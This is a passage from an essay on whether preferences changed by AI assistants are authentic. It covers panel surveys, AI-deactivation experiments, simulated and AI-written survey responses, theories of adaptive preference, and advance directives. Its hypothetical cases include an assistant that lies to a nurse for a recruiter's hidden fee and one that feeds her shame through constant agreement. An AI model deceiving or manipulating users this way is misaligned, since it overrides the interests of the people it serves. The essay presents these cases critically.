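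This bias is especially unhelpful when looking for induced preferences, because it hides the cases in which a system did change what someone wanted. If Marta had no panel record and now gave short hours a 4, she might sincerely remember having given them a 5. Memory can also err in the opposite direction. Michael Conway and Michael Ross found in 1984 that students who had taken a study skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, apparently because they expected the course to have helped. A user who believes her assistant transformed her life may likewise exaggerate how different she used to be.

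People remember events more reliably than they remember their past attitudes. Marta may not remember how much she valued short hours, but she may remember turning down overtime, and the hospital's rota could confirm it.

### Going without AI

Another option is to ask users to stop using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 to go without AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty services. Most participants used AI for practical tasks rather than for company.

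Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also saw more people in person. Some of its members described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from an AI.

Dropout was 14% in the 14-day group and 26% in the one-day group, possibly because the first group could earn $80 for complying and the second less than $6. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for dropout, though such adjustments have the same limits here as in a panel.

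The experiment didn't measure preferences, but a similar one could. Zhao and colleagues expect such designs to become more necessary as people who have never used AI become harder to find. It is less clear what a break can show about *q*. Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone was free to use AI again, there was still a gap in loneliness, of 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered the follow-up. If loneliness depended only on current AI use, the gap should have shrunk as people went back to their old habits. The 14-day group said they were still using AI less, but usage data from those who shared it showed no significant difference. Perhaps the break had started something new, such as a habit of phoning a friend, instead of returning people to an earlier state.

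Suppose Marta gives up her assistant for two weeks and still rates short hours at 4. The assistant might have had no effect on her, or it might have caused the whole fall, since she would still know about the pension and have the new ambitions. People who left X's algorithmic feed likewise still followed the accounts it had shown them. If her rating instead rises to 6, the assistant's influence might be wearing off, or the quiet evenings might have given her a new taste for free time.

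### Simulating the missing answers

Language models can answer a questionnaire in the role of a particular person, so a researcher might hope to use one to fill in the answers Marta would have given years ago. The best-known test is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered surveys as each person. On the General Social Survey, its answers matched the person's own 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own first answers 81% of the time. By that standard, the simulations were about 85% as accurate as the participants, while simulations based only on a person's age, gender, race and politics were 71% as accurate.

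Match rates can make a simulation look better than it is, though. If 70% of a panel prefers short hours, a program that always answers "short hours" will be right 70% of the time without distinguishing one person from another. Correlations across people are a stricter test, and they vary a great deal by subject. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites earlier work on a US election survey in which the correlations reached 0.90 to 0.94. But when Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built simulations from people's earlier survey answers and tested them on 19 new studies, the average correlation with the same people's real answers was about 0.2. Someone's political answers are probably much easier to guess from their background than how they would weigh short hours against pay.

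*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reviews literature that shows the same pattern. Some papers find that simulated samples reproduce group results, while others find that they fail for individuals. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) adds that pilot studies with simulated respondents overestimate effect sizes, which is a serious problem in research meant to measure an effect.

Reconstructing what someone wanted in the past is harder than capturing what they want now. Park and colleagues interviewed and surveyed people within the same few weeks, so their results don't show how well an interview today could recover what someone wanted in 2019. The interviewee would be describing her past from memory, with the bias that Goethals and Reckman found. Old letters or emails would avoid that bias, but then they are the pre-exposure record, and the model only helps to interpret them. On questions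 the letters don't cover, the model can only extrapolate from what similar people tend to say. It might correctly produce the answer of a typical nurse of Marta's age, but it would have no information about a private reason Marta had to answer differently.

A researcher could test backward reconstruction on an existing panel by interviewing members now, having a model reconstruct their answers from ten years ago, and comparing these with the archived answers. Until such tests succeed, a simulated record is a guess about *p*, and datasets shouldn't present it as the person's own answer.

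### Survey answers written by AI

A person may have an AI write her answers for a new record, which was not a problem with older ones. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 with 250 people on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two websites that pay people to take part in studies. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. On the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk.

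Flagged participants also gave different opinions on several questions. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether an AI had chosen those answers or the participants were clicking carelessly.

Even the lower figure is a concern for a panel. Suppose nobody uses AI to answer in the first year and 8% do in the second. Suppose also that the AI rates short hours two points lower, on average, than those members would have. The panel's average then falls by 0.16 points, although nobody's preference has changed. If the standard deviation is 2 points, that is a fall of 0.08 SD, about the size of Facebook's estimated effect on students' mental health.

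Researchers disagree about how serious a threat AI poses to online surveys. Sean Westwood built a program that completes surveys on its own and concluded, in an abstract reproduced in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), that a coherent response no longer implies a human respondent. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that he and others overstate their case and treat separate risks as one. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that concluded "not yet". Both the reply and the study have authors who work for Prolific, although an outside expert called the study rigorous. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global industry of people who fill in surveys fraudulently for money. Fraud would fit the results from Mechanical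 Turk, where 41% of participants in the five-minute survey had closely related internet addresses.

Westwood showed what a program can do, while his critics mostly describe what has happened so far, so both sides could be right. Panel organisers who recruit by post and know their members can keep most fraudsters out. For them, the greater risk is an honest member like Marta, who is tired and lets her assistant draft an answer. Asking people not to do this may help. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific users they had asked to avoid AI and four of the 50 they hadn't, though a gap that small could be chance. When they disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses were low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. They recommend recording keystrokes, but their surveys predate the wide availability of AI agents that can operate a browser, and better agents may learn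 to type like people.

AI may influence answers to some questions more than others. Brooksby and Morozova (2025), in *The What, When and Why of AI Use*, describe a trial that offers people a chatbot during tasks measuring their patience, generosity and attitude to risk. They report little overall change, but a noticeable effect on unintuitive tasks and on those where the AI can suggest a particular number. Their registry entry predates the start of the trial, so these are presumably early results. If they hold up, asking for a rating out of 10 is riskier than asking for a plain choice between two jobs.

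### A record begun now

It is too late to record what most adults wanted before they used chatbots. But answers collected this month will still predate exposure to any system released next month. A panel to collect them could start with 5,000 households chosen at random from an address list, and include everyone aged nine or over. Parents would answer a few questions about younger children. Another 500 households would join each year to replace those that leave and to show how much repeated questioning affects the answers of the rest.

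Members would answer the core questions on this schedule:

| When | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Three times within a fortnight, every year | Reduce noise and measure reliability |
| Just before starting to use a new AI system, then a month and a year later | Record *p* for that system and follow what happens |
| A week before and a week after a major decision | Catch brief influences with lasting results |

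If the errors are independent, averaging three answers from each year lowers the threshold for a reliable change in one person from 1.36 SD to 0.79 SD (1.36/√3). With a standard deviation of 2, that is 1.6 points, which Marta's fall of four would easily exceed.

Some of the core questions should be copied word for word from older surveys, so that the new answers can be compared with the old ones. In others, members would choose between fully described jobs and report their beliefs separately, so that new beliefs can be told from new preferences. Having members rate a few fictional people like Ana would help to detect a change in how they use the scale, and a few choices with real money at stake would be a check on the hypothetical ones. Nobody knows which preferences will be in dispute in 2036, so the survey should also include an open question about what the person most wants from the next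 few years. If a question has to change, half the panel should get the old version and half the new one for a year.

The archive should record members' reasons as carefully as their ratings. Once a year, an interviewer would ask each member why she gave her main answers, whether she expects those reasons to last, what would change her mind, and how she would want others to treat a later change of mind. Speaking to an interviewer makes it harder for her to have an AI assistant answer for her. The archive should keep the recording as well as a summary, because a later researcher may be interested in a remark that nobody thought to code.

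Members would report which AI systems they use, whether those systems remember past conversations, who usually brings up subjects such as work or money, and whether an AI helped with the questionnaire. Self-reports miss a lot, so the panel should also ask members to donate chat logs, lists of the accounts they follow and samples of what their feeds displayed. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that companies own most of the natural long-term data on conversations with AI, and they see voluntary donation as one way to get around this.

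None of this supplies *q* unless some people go without the assistant. When a new assistant comes out, the panel's organizers could offer it at once to a random half of the members who want it and pay the other half to wait six months. Assigning whole households, or workplaces where possible, to the same group would limit how much users influence the people who are waiting. When members drop out, interviewers should try to reach a random sample of them. In the example of the 1,000 assistant users, the 230 who left had fallen by 2.6 points on average, and reaching even 60 of them would reveal most of the missing shift.

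The archive would hold intimate material, and Mitchell and colleagues favour letting people revise their permission during a study (dynamic consent) over having them sign a form once. Members should be able to delete their data, even though the resulting gaps are unlikely to be random. An independent body should run the archive and keep identifiable records away from AI developers, because a file listing what someone wants, why, and what would change her mind would be very useful to anyone trying to persuade her.

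## Is a preference more authentic because it came first?

Marta's brother thinks her first answer better reflects what she really wants because she gave it before she used the assistant. His argument has three premises.

1. Her earlier preference formed without the assistant.
2. A preference that formed without the assistant is free of its influence.
3. A preference that is free of the assistant's influence is her own.

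If all three are true, her earlier preference is her own. To show that it is *more* her own than her present one, he must add that the assistant's influence makes a preference less hers. That doesn't follow either, since a chatbot's question could have brought out the lawyer's wish to paint.

The first premise is true of Marta, though few people have a record that could prove it. The second is true only if the assistant had not already influenced her through colleagues who used it.

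The third premise is the weak one, because a preference that AI didn't influence may still have been shaped by other things. In 1950, before chatbots existed, many people wanted only what poverty, custom or their parents had taught them to want.

Marta's brother could make a more modest claim, that an old preference has had years to become part of someone's friendships, home and plans, so she may lose more of herself if she loses it. Brown mentions a similar idea, that a person who decides every week who she wants to become would hardly seem authentic. But this argument supports lasting preferences, whether or not they came first. If Marta had wanted short hours for only a fortnight when the panel first asked, and has wanted the city ever since, it supports her preference for the city.

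### Sour grapes

In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes on a high trellis, can't reach them, and declares that they are too green. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour grapes* (1982) to criticise utilitarianism, which judges choices by how much welfare they produce and often measures welfare by whether people get what they want. By that measure, as Elster explains in a later book, also called *Sour grapes*, keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm because he doesn't want them, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

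An adaptive preference is one shaped by the options a person has or believes she has. Elster limits the term to cases in which the person doesn't notice the adjustment. He contrasts this with deliberate character planning, in which someone sees that she is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to change what she wants, as Stoic and Buddhist philosophers recommend.

The difference lies mainly in how the preference forms, though it can show in the result. Unnoticed adaptation usually works by belittling whatever is out of reach, and it tends to go too far, leaving people meeker than their situation requires. A person planning her own character tries to appreciate what she has. Elster's example is a man in a less than perfect marriage, who can either dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him or cultivate his wife's good points. If no city hospital would employ Marta, she might find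 herself saying that city nurses are cold careerists, or she might decide to make the most of her free afternoons. She could rate short hours at 8 in both cases. Elster concedes that telling the two apart generally requires looking at how the want formed.

He also distinguishes adaptation from three other processes that matter for judging an AI's influence.

The first is learning. A woman who grew up in the country moves to a city and comes to prefer it. If she just got used to it, moving back to the country will restore her old preference, but if she prefers the city because she now knows both, moving back will not by itself do so. The test isn't perfect because, as Elster notes, addiction can be irreversible too.

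Wishful thinking changes how a person sees her situation, while adaptation changes how she values it. Someone who misses a promotion may tell herself that her superiors fear her ability, a belief that evidence could correct. Or she may decide that the top job isn't worth having, which is harder to refute. La Fontaine's fox is strictly a wishful thinker, because he believes the ripe grapes are unripe.

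A preference that an AI induces is not necessarily adaptive, because adaptation comes from a person's own need to escape frustration rather than from manipulation by others. But an AI can set off adaptation by changing what someone thinks is possible. If an assistant wrongly told Marta that city hospitals never hire nurses over forty, she might lose interest in those hospitals even if the assistant said nothing against city life.

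Elster offers a way to rule out adaptation. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it, is free not to do it, and knows all this, then a lack of alternatives didn't produce her want. This freedom condition would be easy to apply to Marta's first answer. If a city hospital had offered her a job that March and she had turned it down, her 8 was not sour grapes. Elster adds a weaker clue. Someone who wants many things she can't have evidently doesn't habitually adjust her wants to fit her options.

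A preference that meets the condition can still come from addiction or clever advertising, and Elster admits that he has no general criterion for when a want is autonomous, meaning self-governed. Genuine preferences can also fail the condition, since some people whose only road out of the village is closed would have stayed anyway. Failing the condition is therefore a reason to ask more questions rather than to discard the answer.

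Elster also suggests, tentatively, that autonomous preferences should not reverse when the available options change. Suppose Marta prefers the job near home while she can't get one at a city hospital, then prefers the city job as soon as she can. Her preference may have adapted to her options, or she may have learned more about city hospitals once she had a reason to. If she lost the city option again and went back to preferring the job near home, adaptation would be the better explanation.

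### Contentment in bad conditions

Preferences can adapt to conditions far worse than a shortage of jobs. In their introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond*, the collection that contains Elster's chapter, Sen and Williams (1982) note that a person under a harsh regime may not dare to desire freedom, or may lack the experience to desire it.

Amartya Sen's best-known evidence is a survey that health officials conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers reported being ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. Sen's explanation is that the widows had learned to expect very little. They might also have applied the words "ill" and "indifferent" more strictly than the men did. Either way, a researcher who took the answers at face value would have sent doctors to the wrong people.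 The survey asked about health rather than preferences, but it shows that a record can mislead even when AI could not have influenced it.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln in southern India. For years she carried bricks on her head for less pay than the men got, and she could not be promoted to the skilled jobs reserved for men. She didn't protest, because she regarded this as how things were. Nussbaum also describes women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had felt no anger about their situation before a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker.

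The programme induced those demands. If a chatbot had led the discussions instead, Marta's brother would have to say that the women really preferred to put up with the old conditions and that their wish for clean water wasn't really their own.

Nussbaum judges such cases against a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, such as live in good health, get an education and be safe from violence. Critics object that somebody has to write the list, and that an outsider could use it to overrule a woman who has thought carefully about her own life. Nussbaum replies that the list protects opportunities and doesn't require anyone to take them, so a woman with enough food may still choose to fast. This reply answers much of the charge of paternalism, but it doesn't settle whether a particular woman's wish to fast is her own.

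Serene Khader's 2011 account also relies on an idea of human flourishing. She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is incompatible with basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if the person would probably give it up on reflection in better conditions. She is wary of treating deprived people as though they couldn't think for themselves. A woman who lets the men of the house eat first may dislike the custom intensely and have concluded that defying it would do her more harm than good.

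Using this account to decide what is authentic raises a difficulty. Consider a woman who grew up hungry and gives away much of her food because of a religious conviction she has examined for decades. If she would probably abandon the practice in a more comfortable life, her preference meets all three of Khader's conditions, yet it seems as much her own as anything she wants. Khader can reply that she meant her account to help development workers see which preferences they should invite people to reconsider, rather than to decide which are authentic, and a preference can be worth reconsidering even when it is the person's own.

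### Is adaptation itself the fault?

In 2011 Ben Colburn proposed that adaptation threatens autonomy because it works covertly. He calls an influence covert if it can explain a person's preference only while she is unaware of it. For example, the fox can hardly go on thinking the grapes are sour once he realises he thinks so because he can't reach them. Character planning is not covert, because the planner knows what she is doing and why.

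Colburn's idea applies easily to AI, where it suggests asking whether a user would keep her new preference if she knew what had produced it. But people can keep an adapted preference even after they notice its cause. Jayamma might have agreed that she had stopped wanting a better job because women never got one, and still not wanted it. Her lack of options would have shaped her preference without needing to stay hidden from her. Colburn must either accept that her preference is autonomous or find some other fault in it.

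Other philosophers doubt that adaptive preferences are usually flawed. Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many are fully rational. A dancer who injures her knee and comes to prefer teaching has adapted to having fewer options, but it would be odd to tell her that her love of teaching doesn't count. Bruckner separates good cases from bad ones by how the person appraises the preference. But that appraisal may have adapted too. For years, the women in Andhra Pradesh might have considered their contentment sensible.

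Dale Dorsey went further in 2017 and called adaptation a red herring. He takes no position on whether the standard examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. Two versions of Marta could both prefer the job near home, know the same facts and have thought equally hard, though one came to her preference after a city hospital rejected her and the other always had it. The rejection alone seems a poor reason to give the first less say over her life. If she is deceiving herself about city hospitals, the problem is self-deception, which would be just as much of a problem in someone who had never been rejected.

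Seena Eftekhari's reply to Dorsey, *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), identifies a mistake in some adaptive preferences. People change the meaning of the reasons that support the new preference. Marta might always have said that she wants a job in which she keeps learning. After the rejection she says she will learn most in the job near home, but "learning" now includes getting to know the neighbours. She appears to be applying her old standard, but she has replaced it.

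Dorsey could accept all of this and say that the fault is bad reasoning, which can occur without any adaptation.

That part of his argument is convincing, but adaptation can still be a warning sign, because people with few options have a motive to make this kind of mistake. Similarly, if an AI induced a preference, researchers have a reason to look for deception, pressure or bad reasoning, though they may not find any.

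### Endorsement, history and attention

In Harry Frankfurt's account, a desire is a person's own when she endorses it, regardless of when it began. She endorses it through a higher-order desire to have it and act on it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but wants not to want it, so when he takes it, he acts on a desire that is not his own. On this view, Marta's preference for the city is hers if she is glad to have it, even if it is only six months old.

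But an assistant could change both levels. Over many evenings it might lead Marta to want the city job and also to admire ambitious people, so that she endorses her new desire completely. Frankfurt later put more weight on wholeheartedness, meaning endorsement without inner conflict, but a thorough enough manipulator could produce that too.

John Christman therefore adds a condition about history. A desire is a person's own if, on reflection, she would accept how it arose. Marta might be happy with her new preference until she learns that the assistant's developer earns a commission from city hospitals. If that makes her disown the preference, it fails Christman's test even though it passed Frankfurt's.

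The person who judges the history may herself be a product of it. Someone whose parents trained her from infancy to obey may look back on the training with gratitude. Christman anticipates this and requires that the reflection be free of distorting influences. But deciding which influences distort reflection is almost as hard as answering the original question.

Brown applies Frankfurt's idea to recommender systems and pairs it with self-understanding. Brown imagines scrolling past one video and watching another for twelve seconds. The viewer may have enjoyed it, hated it, thought it a waste of time but found it eye-catching, or stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking to him. A recommender that relies on viewing time treats all these cases alike. Brown concludes that such systems, by design, pull people away from the desires they endorse. In an experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues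 that Brown cites, 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and kept them to the end without being paid to. An old viewing log may therefore record habits its owner was trying to break.

Recommenders can also help people understand themselves. Brown mentions the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting lesbian and bisexual stories and music. An earlier record of how she saw herself would have been sincere but incomplete. In a contrasting example, Farah, who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim, keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She decides that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts avoiding her relatives, but the system chose the posts because of her neighbourhood. Brown proposes that recommenders explain their choices, which would have let Farah see that the posts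 revealed nothing about her.

However, endorsement can reflect prejudice. A man whose upbringing taught him to be ashamed of his attraction to other men may sincerely want to be rid of it. If endorsement were the only test, he would become more authentic as he got better at suppressing it. Self-understanding might lead him to reject the shame instead, but Brown treats endorsement and self-understanding as separate dimensions and doesn't say which should prevail when they conflict.

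These accounts call for quite different records.

| Account | Question about a preference | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | Could she have done otherwise, and did she know it? | The options open to her and the ones she knew about |
| Khader | Would she keep it in better conditions? | Her living conditions, and her answers after they improve |
| Colburn | Would it survive her learning its cause? | Her explanation of the preference and evidence of its actual cause |
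| Frankfurt | Does she want to have it? | Whether she endorsed it |
| Christman | Would she accept how it arose? | The process and her reasons |
| Brown | Does she endorse what holds her attention, and understand why she sees it? | Her habits of attention, her view of them, and why the system showed her each item |

Marta's rating of 8 provides almost none of this information, because it records only how strong she said her preference was on one day. Even an interview about her reasons could miss influences she hadn't noticed.

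### When an AI changes minds with facts

The conspiracy-belief experiments in *Just the Facts* show a change that an AI caused but that is hard to call inauthentic. A total of 2,193 US adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In the first experiment's standard version, an AI then argued against the theory, and average confidence fell by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. In the second experiment, it fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 among people who had talked to an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, which leaves little doubt that the AI's arguments lowered confidence.

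The researchers then changed one feature of the conversation at a time. When they told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, confidence fell by only 3.8 points. When they warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, confidence fell by 9.1 points, which was not detectably different from the drop in the standard version. People who changed their minds mostly said that facts and logic had persuaded them, which agrees with the experimental results.

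This is roughly what Colburn's test requires. Participants could know that the AI was trying to persuade them, say what had persuaded them, and still change their minds. But the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so the researchers might have missed a warning that weakened the effect by a third. The AI that had to argue without facts also told more stories and appealed more to people's feelings, so the two versions differed in several ways at once.

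These results concern beliefs, and they apply only partly to preferences. A belief can be true or false, so good evidence is a good reason to change it, whoever supplies the evidence. Many preferences rest on beliefs, so good evidence can be a reason to change them too. Marta's assistant found the contract that guaranteed her pension, which gave her a reason to prefer the city job. That reason would have been just as good if a union official had shown her the contract. If she would not otherwise have found the contract, her preference is AI-induced, but she would have no reason to disown it.

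The case is different if Marta knows everything relevant about both jobs and comes to care more about money than about time. No fact about the jobs could show that she was wrong before. Arguments can still help her think about what matters to her, but she can't check the answer as she could check whether the moon landing happened. A conversation can also be unfair even if every statement in it is true. For example, an assistant could tell her twelve true things about city salaries and never mention the commute.

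A similar experiment on preferences would help. Researchers could randomly assign people to an assistant that gives only facts about two jobs or to an assistant that only encourages them to take one of the jobs, then have everyone rank fully described jobs. If encouragement alone changed people's rankings, there would be more reason to ask whether they would accept how that happened.

### Reflection or steering

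An experiment can sometimes show that an AI caused a change without showing what kind of change it was. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion on one of three US policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. For the next seven minutes, some participants talked to an AI instructed to stay neutral and ask what they knew, what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, on their own, and the rest watched an irrelevant video. Everyone gave their opinion again and then discussed the policy in groups of three. The analysis covers 1,173 people.

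After the seven minutes, 30.1% of those who talked to the AI gave a different answer on the seven-point scale, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote alone and 17.4% of those who watched the video. The video can't have given people reasons to change their minds about facial recognition, so that group's changes probably reflect noise and second thoughts. The AI conversation raised the share who changed by about 13 percentage points compared with the video.

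A participant who moves from 5 to 4 may have realised, while answering a neutral question, that she had been assuming something false. Or she may have guessed the AI's opinion from which assumptions it questioned, and drifted towards it. Her ratings would be the same in either case, and Li and colleagues accept that the shift could be either reflection or steering.

They take some reassurance from the fact that, by the end of the group discussion, people in all three groups had moved about equally far from their first answers (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points), and the average direction didn't differ between groups. The AI seems to have brought forward changes that discussion would have produced anyway, which counts against a strong, lasting push in one direction. But groups can move equally far for different reasons. The discussion may also have corrected some steering that would otherwise have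 lasted, and most people who talk to a chatbot don't go on to discuss the subject with two strangers.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could check the transcripts for whether the participant or the AI first raised the consideration that changed her mind. They could also assign people to AIs that have opposite hidden leanings but the same instruction to ask questions. If people's opinions shifted toward their AI's leaning, the questions would be steering them.

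Thinking alone isn't a neutral standard either. People who wrote by themselves ended up with slightly more extreme opinions than those who watched the video. The researchers link this to the theory that people reasoning alone tend to gather support for what they already believe. If Marta had spent her evenings with a notebook instead of an assistant, she might have become surer of her first answer without better reasons for it.

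### Four histories behind the same two answers

Here, Marta's preference counts as sound if she formed it knowing her real alternatives and without relying on important falsehoods, and if she would accept how it arose after reflecting on it freely. Otherwise it counts as distorted. In each of the following cases, she rates short hours at 8 and a year later at 4, and the assistant caused the drop.

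In the first case, both preferences are sound. A city hospital offers Marta a job in March, and she turns it down because her daughter has exams that summer. She gives the panel's interviewer this reason. After the exams, the assistant suggests that she reconsider the city and accurately describes both contracts, including the longer commute. She visits the ward and changes her mind. Her brother is right that the earlier 8 was her own preference, but her reason for it no longer applies, and the later 4 is also her own.

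In the second case, a distorted preference replaces a sound one. Marta turns down the same offer for the same reason, but a recruitment agency runs her assistant and earns a hidden fee for every nurse it places. The assistant tells her, falsely, that her present hospital is about to close. She would be furious if she found out. Here the record does what her brother wants, because the rejected offer and her stated reason show which preference the agency displaced. But the lie and the hidden fee distort the later preference, and would do so even if no earlier record existed.

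In the third case, the earlier preference is the less trustworthy one. Marta trained abroad, and city hospitals don't recognise her qualification. After two rejections she starts saying that city nurses have no life outside work, and she gives short hours an 8. Then the assistant tells her that the rules have changed. She talks to nurses in the city, realises she had been unfair to them, and finds that she likes the work enough to accept the hours. If the panel had asked which jobs were open to her in March, her answer would have given grounds to doubt the 8. Without that question, the 8 looks as trustworthy as the earlier answers in the first two cases, and anyone who used it to correct her present preference would be restoring one she had formed because she couldn't get a city job.

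In the fourth case, both preferences are distorted. Marta's parents brought her up to believe that a good mother is always home when school ends, and made her afraid to question it. That fear accounts for the 8. Her assistant then spends months agreeing with every harsh thing she says about herself, until she is ashamed of having an ordinary job and wants the city mainly to escape the shame. Her brother correctly notices that the assistant has distorted what she wants, and he concludes that the 8 must be her authentic preference. But going back to it would only replace the assistant's pressure with her parents'. With accurate information and some time away from both, she might settle on short hours, the city, or a course of study that neither questionnaire mentioned. Records from before she used the assistant can't contain that preference, because she hasn't formed it yet.

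## When earlier and later wishes conflict, which should be followed?

A wish can be fully a person's own and still be out of date. Marta, for example, wanted short hours only until her daughter had finished her exams. Showing that a wish is authentic therefore does not settle which wish other people should act on.

The later wish should usually be followed. If Marta places an order on Monday and cancels it on Tuesday, the shop cancels it without asking on which day she knew herself better. The question is hard when someone saw a change coming and tried to guard against it, or can no longer make decisions as she once could.

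### The Russian nobleman

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his later self. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to revoke the document.

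Most people think that someone of sound mind can waive a promise made to him. The wife doesn't think her husband's judgment has failed, so she needs another reason to refuse. Parfit suggests that because she made her promise to the young man, only he can release her, and he no longer exists in the sense that matters to her.

The last of these claims draws on what Parfit calls the Complex View of personal identity. On this view, a person's survival consists in bodily continuity and in psychological links such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character. These links can be strong or weak, so survival is a matter of degree, as it is for nations. After the Norman Conquest, it may be unclear whether the old nation survived, but someone who knows how its people and government changed has nothing further to discover. Similarly, the wife can say that her husband has changed or that a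 later self has replaced him, and the second may seem to her to express more of the truth. Parfit claims only that the Complex View makes her refusal more plausible.

The same view also counts against the nobleman. If the older man is a different self, the young man has given away someone else's inheritance. Parfit finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves. In *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients*, the law professor Rebecca Dresser asks whether the wife should keep a promise to someone who no longer exists if doing so would thwart a strong interest of her present husband.

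Sympathy for the peasants may also affect how readers judge the case. Suppose instead that the young man is a snob who arranges to evict the peasants and makes his wife promise never to stop it, then grows kinder with age and asks her to stop it. The argument for refusing him is the same, but few people would want her to refuse. So the fact that someone has lost his earlier ideals can't be enough to give his earlier self control.

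### Advance directives in dementia

An advance directive is a person's instruction about her medical care in case she becomes unable to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a woman who identifies deeply with her intellect and doesn't want anyone to prolong her life if she develops dementia. Once she develops it, she no longer minds losing her intellect, and she enjoys gardening and music. Suppose she then catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

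The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would say that her right to autonomy requires doctors to follow the directive. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) concludes that the main point of autonomy is integrity, meaning that it lets people shape their lives around their own values. This explains why autonomy protects even smokers who admit that smoking is bad for them. If choices deserved respect only because people usually know their own interests best, those smokers would not be protected. A directive would also have little force, because people are poor judges of circumstances they have never experienced. A person with serious dementia can no longer shape her life around her values, but she could when she wrote the directive. Dworkin also assumes that she is still the same person, and he accepts that many of his conclusions would fail if she were not.

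Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one. If the man is competent when he pleads for blood, Dworkin would give it to him, even if he is sure to regret it the next day. If an accident has temporarily deranged him, Dworkin would withhold it. The man wants the blood and would later regret it in both cases, but Dworkin treats them differently because he thinks only a competent person can cancel his own earlier decision. He applies this to permanent dementia too, and accepts that it has "austere consequences". If a patient with dementia pleads for treatment she once refused in advance, Dworkin thinks giving it would violate her autonomy, though there may be other good reasons to treat her, such as compassion.

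But the Witness will recover, unlike the woman with dementia. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respecting someone's autonomy means honouring only the desires she still has. The Witness arguably still has convictions that are out of reach for a few days, whereas the woman has lost hers.

Dresser would give priority to the patient's present interests. Illness can change what makes life worth living, and a patient who has lost the capacity to decide can't revise her instructions. She also can't value having once exercised her rights, so following the directive brings her no present benefit and may harm her. Dresser's more radical argument, drawn from Parfit's theory, is that if few psychological links remain, the woman who signed the directive may be a different person from the patient, with no more right than a stranger to decide the patient's fate. Parfit's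 theory therefore weakens the signer's claim, although it seemed to strengthen the young nobleman's.

Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, also cites research showing that people often overestimate how much illness and injury would reduce their well-being, so a directive may rest on a mistaken forecast. But someone can expect to be content with dementia and still find the prospect degrading, in which case her forecast is not mistaken.

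The main objection to Dresser is that not all interests depend on experience. In a later book, Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal, from critical interests, which are interests in what one values becoming a reality. The encyclopedia's example is a sailor who cares about preserving his wooden boat. It makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even after he dies. Likewise, the woman may still have an interest in avoiding a life she considered undignified, even though she no longer understands that interest.

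In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputes Dworkin's view of what dementia takes away, arguing that patients can still form critical interests. She separates the ability to hold values from the ability to act on them in a complicated world. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to organise a family visit but still think that family matters. Jaworska would have a surrogate, who makes decisions for the patient, help the patient live by that value. The patient's advance directive would regain its authority only if the patient could no longer value anything, and even then Jaworska thinks a strong present interest in staying alive could outweigh it.

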